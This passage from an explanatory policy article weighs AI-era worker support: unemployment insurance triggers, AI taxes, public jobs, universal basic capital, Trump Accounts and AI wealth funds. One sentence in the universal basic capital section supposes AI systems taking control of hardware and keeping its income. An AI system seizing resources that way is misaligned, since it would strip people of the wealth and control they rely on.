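The simplest scheme would insure people against losing a job for any reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that a subsidy designed for radiologists would have been wasted, and that nobody yet knows whether younger or mid-career workers will need more help. A general scheme is also fairer, because under a scheme only for workers displaced by AI, a well-paid analyst replaced by software could get far more than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

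Equitable Growth's review reaches much the same conclusion, though it would allow some extra help for people whose skills AI has made less valuable. Workers in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically, and officials would have a legal deadline for processing claims. The review also proposes offering help before a layoff, when almost no federal retraining money is available, to people who want to change careers. Some of the extra help would go to people it isn't meant for, but the trade programme screened applicants so strictly that it excluded many who should have qualified.

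In November 2026 the organisation followed this with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts more weight on gathering evidence. It recommends collecting data frequently on AI use and job changes, and exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could expand as the effects grew. The two approaches are compatible, but a programme that waits for clear data will probably start late, since economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced young people's employment since 2022.

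### Benefits that grow automatically

A law can make unemployment benefits expand automatically as unemployment rises, without a new act of Congress. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers, and let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

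That threshold suits a deep recession better than it suits AI. If all 6.1 million workers in the occupations that Manning and Aguirre call vulnerable lost their jobs at once, and everyone else kept theirs, unemployment would rise only from 4.0 to about 7.6 percent. The clerks would find almost no clerical vacancies in the country, and they still wouldn't get the full 52 weeks. People who give up looking also drop out of the unemployment figures, so the rate can fall while their prospects get worse. A threshold based on how long people take to find work would respond to AI much sooner.

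Extra benefits would also need funding. The Trade Act of 1974 created a fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but no government ever put it into effect. Equitable Growth suggests a similar fund for AI, perhaps paid for by taxing the companies that profit most. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill with the same aim in September 2026. Supporters quoted in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe a tax on the technology industry that would pay for training and a stronger safety net through an "AI Horizon Fund". If companies wait for downturns to lay off workers, though, their profits could fall just as claims rise, so the fund would need either large reserves or permission to borrow.

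State offices would also have to be able to administer the insurance. In 2020 Congress wanted to replace most of what unemployed people had been earning, but many states' computers could not recalculate each person's benefit as a new percentage of their earnings. Congress added a flat $600 a week instead, and most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Upgrading those systems takes years, and it would be useful however AI develops.

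### If there is no next job

This kind of insurance supports people until they find another job, and most people can find one. Half of unemployed Americans find work within three months, according to the Miami Herald. The clerk in the second column of the table is the difficult case. A typical state would pay that clerk a tenth of the lost wages, and wage insurance would add nothing, however generous its terms.

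Marinescu therefore argues that the government should insure people's incomes and help them into new work if AI causes only short spells of unemployment. If AI causes lasting joblessness on a large scale, Marinescu argues for a guaranteed income and less concern with encouraging people to look for jobs that don't exist. Monroe (2026) likewise argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that widespread displacement would call for more than unemployment insurance.

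The government could also create jobs for displaced workers. Edwards (2026), an economist, suggests letting people choose public employment instead of benefits. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax the use of AI and, if the technology caused mass unemployment, spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Paying the clerk's old wage for a year would cost $41,600, four times as much as 26 weeks of benefits, but the country would get a year of work in return.

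Edwards thinks the main obstacle to any long-term support in the United States is health insurance, because most working families get theirs through an employer. Laid-off workers can usually keep their plan for a while if they pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, or $2,250 a month, which is more than the clerk's unemployment benefit of $1,733 a month. Some families could get Medicaid or a subsidised private plan, but the rules vary by state and income.

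Continuing to pay ten million people like the clerk $400 a week for as long as they had no work would cost the government $208 billion a year, or about two-thirds of 1 percent of GDP, before any lost taxes. A country growing richer from AI could afford it. But those people would be living on half pay permanently, and any Congress could vote to cut the payments.

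## How could people without wealth acquire capital in advance?

A clerk who lives on $400 a week from the government needs every future Congress to keep paying it. With $520,000 in shares, the clerk could get the same income by spending 4 percent of them a year, without depending on a vote. Hardly any clerk will ever save that much, so some economists and politicians want governments to give people capital, or help them buy it, before AI takes over much of today's paid work. The most ambitious version is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets.

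### Why it matters when a government buys

Capital is cheapest while most people doubt that it will be worth much. At the price on 3 December 2026, 1 percent of Anthropic would cost about $16 billion. When the company was worth $5 billion, 1 percent would have cost $50 million. But nobody knew then which AI companies would succeed, so a government would have had to buy stakes in dozens of them, and most of those stakes might now be worth very little.

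Buying shares in general carries a milder version of the same risk. Suppose a government spends $25,000 on shares for a worker that pay $1,000 a year. If AI triples profits, the worker gets $3,000 a year, and the government would have had to spend about $75,000 on the same shares if it had waited. If AI falls short of expectations and profits halve, the worker gets $500 a year, and waiting would have been better.

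Share prices already reflect investors' expectation that AI will raise profits, so a government that buys shares early is paying for a hedge and can't count on a bargain. A government that plans to tax later pays nothing if wages hold up, but if they don't, it has to raise the money and win the votes during the crisis.

### Which capital would become scarce

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, the economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka ask who would receive the income in an economy that AI could run. Their model economy needs hardware and thinking. Hardware means machines and buildings, including computer chips and robots. Thinking comes from people or from AI software. Neither hardware nor thinking can replace the other, because a robot needs instructions and instructions need a machine to carry them out. In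 a simple version of the model:

hardware's share of income = α × (K ÷ Y)^θ

Here K is the amount of hardware, Y is total output, and α (alpha) sets how much hardware matters. θ (theta) is negative, so the share rises as hardware becomes scarce relative to output. The table shows what happens as thinking becomes more plentiful while hardware stays at 100. I set α at 0.5 and θ at −1 to keep the sums easy.

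| Thinking | Output | Share to owners of hardware | Share to thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 99% | 1% |

In the last row, thinking is a hundred times as plentiful as before, but output has only doubled because hardware is scarce. If people still supply 100 units of thinking and AI supplies the rest equally well, people earn a hundredth of the remaining 1 percent of income.

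This applies only once AI can do every essential task. Even then, hardware's share of income approaches 100 percent only if thinking keeps growing faster than hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two eventually grow at the same rate, which in this formula would hold hardware's share steady at a lower level. If factories could build chips and robots quickly enough, hardware owners might get 80 percent of income instead of nearly all of it.

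In the model, a tax on tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their software, would reduce inequality at first because a few companies own most of the AI software. But as software becomes abundant, its share of income would shrink towards zero, and so would the tax revenue. Consumption taxes would keep raising revenue, but they would reduce inequality less than a tax aimed at the owners of hardware.

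### Owning hardware or taxing it

Universal basic capital gives people a claim on the income from hardware. A government can pay out the same amount by taxing that income to fund a basic income. Suppose the economy produces $90,000 per person, and 40 percent of that goes to owners of capital. A public fund that owned a fifth of all capital would receive $7,200 per person, and a 20 percent tax on income from capital would raise the same amount. The table shows what happens if AI doubles output and raises capital's share to 90 percent, ignoring wear and tear and tax avoidance.

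| Yearly payment to each person | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic income fixed at $7,200 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Basic income fixed at 8 percent of GDP | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| Basic income from a 20 percent tax on capital income | $7,200 | $32,400 |
| Dividends from a fund that owns 20 percent of capital | $7,200 | $32,400 |

A basic income therefore keeps up only if the law links it to income from capital. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to resist this. Under a tax, owners gain by hiding income, moving capital abroad, or lobbying for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. They have less room to do this if the public already owns the shares, although Growiec and colleagues call this prediction speculative.

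They also discuss two schemes that would make avoidance harder. In one, large companies would give a public fund some of their shares, based on their sales in the country, so moving the head office abroad wouldn't help. In the other, the government would limit the number of chips and robots and auction permits to build them. Companies would have to pay before they had any profits to hide, and citizens would share the proceeds.

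People must not be able to sell their basic capital, or the shares could soon end up with the rich again. The model also assumes that AI serves human aims. If AI systems came to control the hardware and kept the income, owning shares on paper would not help people.

### Helping people save

Governments could also help people build up their own capital. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose personal accounts, invested in financial assets, that people could draw on during long spells of unemployment. Governments could subsidise contributions from low earners, require employers to match what workers contribute, or make saving compulsory. One study they cite found that compulsory contributions displaced only about 30 percent of voluntary ones.

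A household that saves $200 a month would take 60 months to build a three-month fund of $12,000. If the government added a $100 match each month, the household would get there in 40 months, at a public cost of $4,000. Having the full fund sooner would be valuable if a layoff came in 2030. But a family that cannot save would get nothing from the match, and Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues found that in most of the 12 countries with data, the poorest fifth of households spend more than their income.

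Compulsory saving reaches those families, but it takes money they need. The same paper cites evidence that compulsory pensions in Israel may have led lower-income households to spend less. When Israel extended compulsory pensions to self-employed people, it cut taxes for the lower earners among them, which seems a sensible way to limit the harm. The paper also suggests that countries where people already save a lot could let them withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early, but only after the government declares a prolonged unemployment emergency. This would cost the state little at first but leave people with less for retirement.

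### An account for every American child

The United States launched Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for children under 18, in July 2026. The Treasury gives $1,000 to each child who is a US citizen born between 2025 and 2028, and families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year. From age 18, children can use the money for purposes such as university fees or buying a house, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026).

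Early signups came disproportionately from better-off families. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* reports that about 39 percent of the children eligible for the $1,000 were enrolled when signups passed 6 million. Families earning at least $200,000 held 14 percent of the accounts, although they make up only about 5 percent of households with children.

By October, parents had opened accounts for 10 million children, and the Treasury had automatically opened them for the other 60 million. But a parent still has to claim the account through an app before the Treasury pays the $1,000, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026), so many of the new accounts are empty. ABC News reports total deposits of $2.2 billion, an average of about $31 per child. Datoc (2026) reports in *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first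 five days* that 70 percent of personal contributions in that period were under $250.

About 3.6 million babies are born in the country each year, so the $1,000 deposits would cost about $3.6 billion a year if every family claimed them. The table shows what one deposit would be worth at 18, after inflation.

| Growth in the value of the shares | Value at 18 | Yearly income at 4 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
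| 5 percent a year | $2,407 | $96 |
| 10 percent a year | $5,560 | $222 |
| 5 percent for 8 years, then 30 percent for 10 | $20,368 | $815 |
| 30 percent a year | $112,455 | $4,498 |

The $4,498 a year in the last row would buy a lot if prices stayed the same. But if the economy also grew by 30 percent a year, it would be 112 times larger, and the deposit would still be worth only about 1 percent of a year's average output per person. Faster growth alone can't make a small stake large relative to everyone else's. Its relative value increases only if capital owners' share of income rises. That share is already about 40 percent, so it can rise at most 2.5-fold.

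Family contributions make far more difference than the government's $1,000 deposit. At 5 percent growth, a child whose family also added $5,000 at the end of every year would have about $143,000 at 18, nearly 60 times as much as a child with only the deposit. A scheme meant for people without wealth would need to put more into poor children's accounts. A 2023 bill by Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley would have done that, with $1,000 at birth and up to $2,000 a year after that for the poorest children. At the same growth rate, those children would have about $59,000 at 18. Yearly deposits averaging $1,000 across 70 million children would cost $70 billion a year.

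Any scheme for children also takes a long time to help. The first children to get the $1,000 turn 18 in 2043, three years after Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. A 45-year-old clerk gets nothing. If the clerk has a ten-year-old, the child has an account but doesn't get the $1,000, and any money the clerk adds can't be withdrawn until about 2034.

### Funds that pay everyone a dividend

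A public fund can pay adults and children as soon as it has enough money. The best-known example is in Alaska, where voters created a fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. Since 1982, it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment but increased part-time work.

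Alaska's Permanent Fund took decades to build and holds more than $100,000 per resident, which shows how much capital even a modest annual dividend can require. The fund could pay each resident more than $1,000 a year, but the state also uses its earnings to run public services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid, and politicians have argued over its size ever since.

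Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national fund to take half of the major AI companies, a stake worth about $7 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). Spending 4 percent of the fund each year would give each American about $820, roughly what Alaskans have received in a poor year. Most Americans polled in July thought AI companies should hand over half their stock (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

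Cameron objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds. For example, an oil field pays its government in cash, whereas young AI companies usually reinvest whatever they earn, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay a dividend. Another problem, according to the model, is that AI software may eventually earn very little. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, includes a similar scenario in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity. A fund that also owned chipmakers, data centres, robot factories and ordinary companies would be safer.

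Public ownership may also weaken regulation, since strict rules could reduce the value of the government's own shares. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed such a fund, the National AI Dividend Fund, in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

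The table compares the three approaches for a 45-year-old clerk. Under matched saving, the clerk and the government each put in $50 a month, and the investments grow by 5 percent a year.

| Scheme | Who gains most | What the clerk gets in five years | Public cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched saving | People with money to spare | About $6,800, including $3,000 of their own | $600 a year per saver |
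| $1,000 at birth | Children born in 2025–2028 | Nothing | About $3.6 billion a year |
| $7 trillion fund | Everyone equally | About $4,100 in dividends | $7 trillion, unless companies give up the shares |

If companies gave up the shares, existing shareholders would bear the cost, including workers who own shares through retirement funds. None of these schemes comes close to replacing a salary. If the clerk continued the matched saving until 65, the account would hold about $40,600 and could pay about $1,620 a year. That is 8 percent of the $20,800 the clerk would lose each year if a $41,600 wage halved.

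### Cash or capital

A poor family may have better uses for $1,000 than shares. If it owes $1,000 on a credit card at 25 percent interest, paying off the debt saves $250 a year, while shares growing at 5 percent earn $50. Shares can also lose value just when the family needs the money. Letting people sell would help in an emergency, but it conflicts with the rule that people must keep their basic capital. A fund that pays cash dividends reduces this conflict, because the family can spend the dividends while the fund keeps the shares.

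In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, offer some possible reasons for the state to choose capital for people instead of giving them cash to spend or invest. People might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership could also protect everyone from a few very rich people gaining too much power, and a large public fund could buy private companies that small investors can't.

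Small stakes provide little protection of that kind. If all the children born from 2025 to 2028 got their $1,000, their shares would be worth about $14 billion, compared with the $32.9 trillion held by the top 1 percent of households. A public fund could vote as a large shareholder, but politicians would control the votes. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which citizens own machines that they can switch off, as workers can now strike. They acknowledge that such switches on critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous.

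### Share now or tax later

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He wrote that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). An advantage of taxing later is that the government doesn't have to guess which companies will win or spend money on a crisis that may never come. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on highly autonomous AI systems to harvesting a resource that grows back, because taking too much early leaves less to tax later. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year.

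Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, reply that by the time such taxes are necessary, the people who control AI may be powerful enough to avoid them. Like the blogger Rudolf, they worry that governments and companies will need ordinary people much less. They would therefore spread skills, computing power and ownership early, and they cite the GI Bill, which helped American veterans of the Second World War pay for education and homes.

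Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose work employers don't value highly, and they enforce taxes on rich people who would prefer not to pay. But most voters in those countries still work, so these payments are only weak evidence about a society where few people do.

Early ownership doesn't fully solve the problem of power either. If AI owners could defeat a tax, they might also persuade politicians to sell the public fund, or they might move their best business into a new company the fund doesn't own. Alaskans could do little when their governor cut the dividend. Shares in each person's own name would probably be harder to take away, because the government would have to confiscate them openly from millions of voters.

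A government that doesn't want to rely heavily on either approach could start a small fund now and pass a tax on capital income that takes effect only if labour's share of the economy falls below, say, 50 percent. Capital owners who doubt this will happen would have less reason to fight the tax today. A later Congress could still repeal it, but it would have to do so while workers were losing income and expecting money from the tax.
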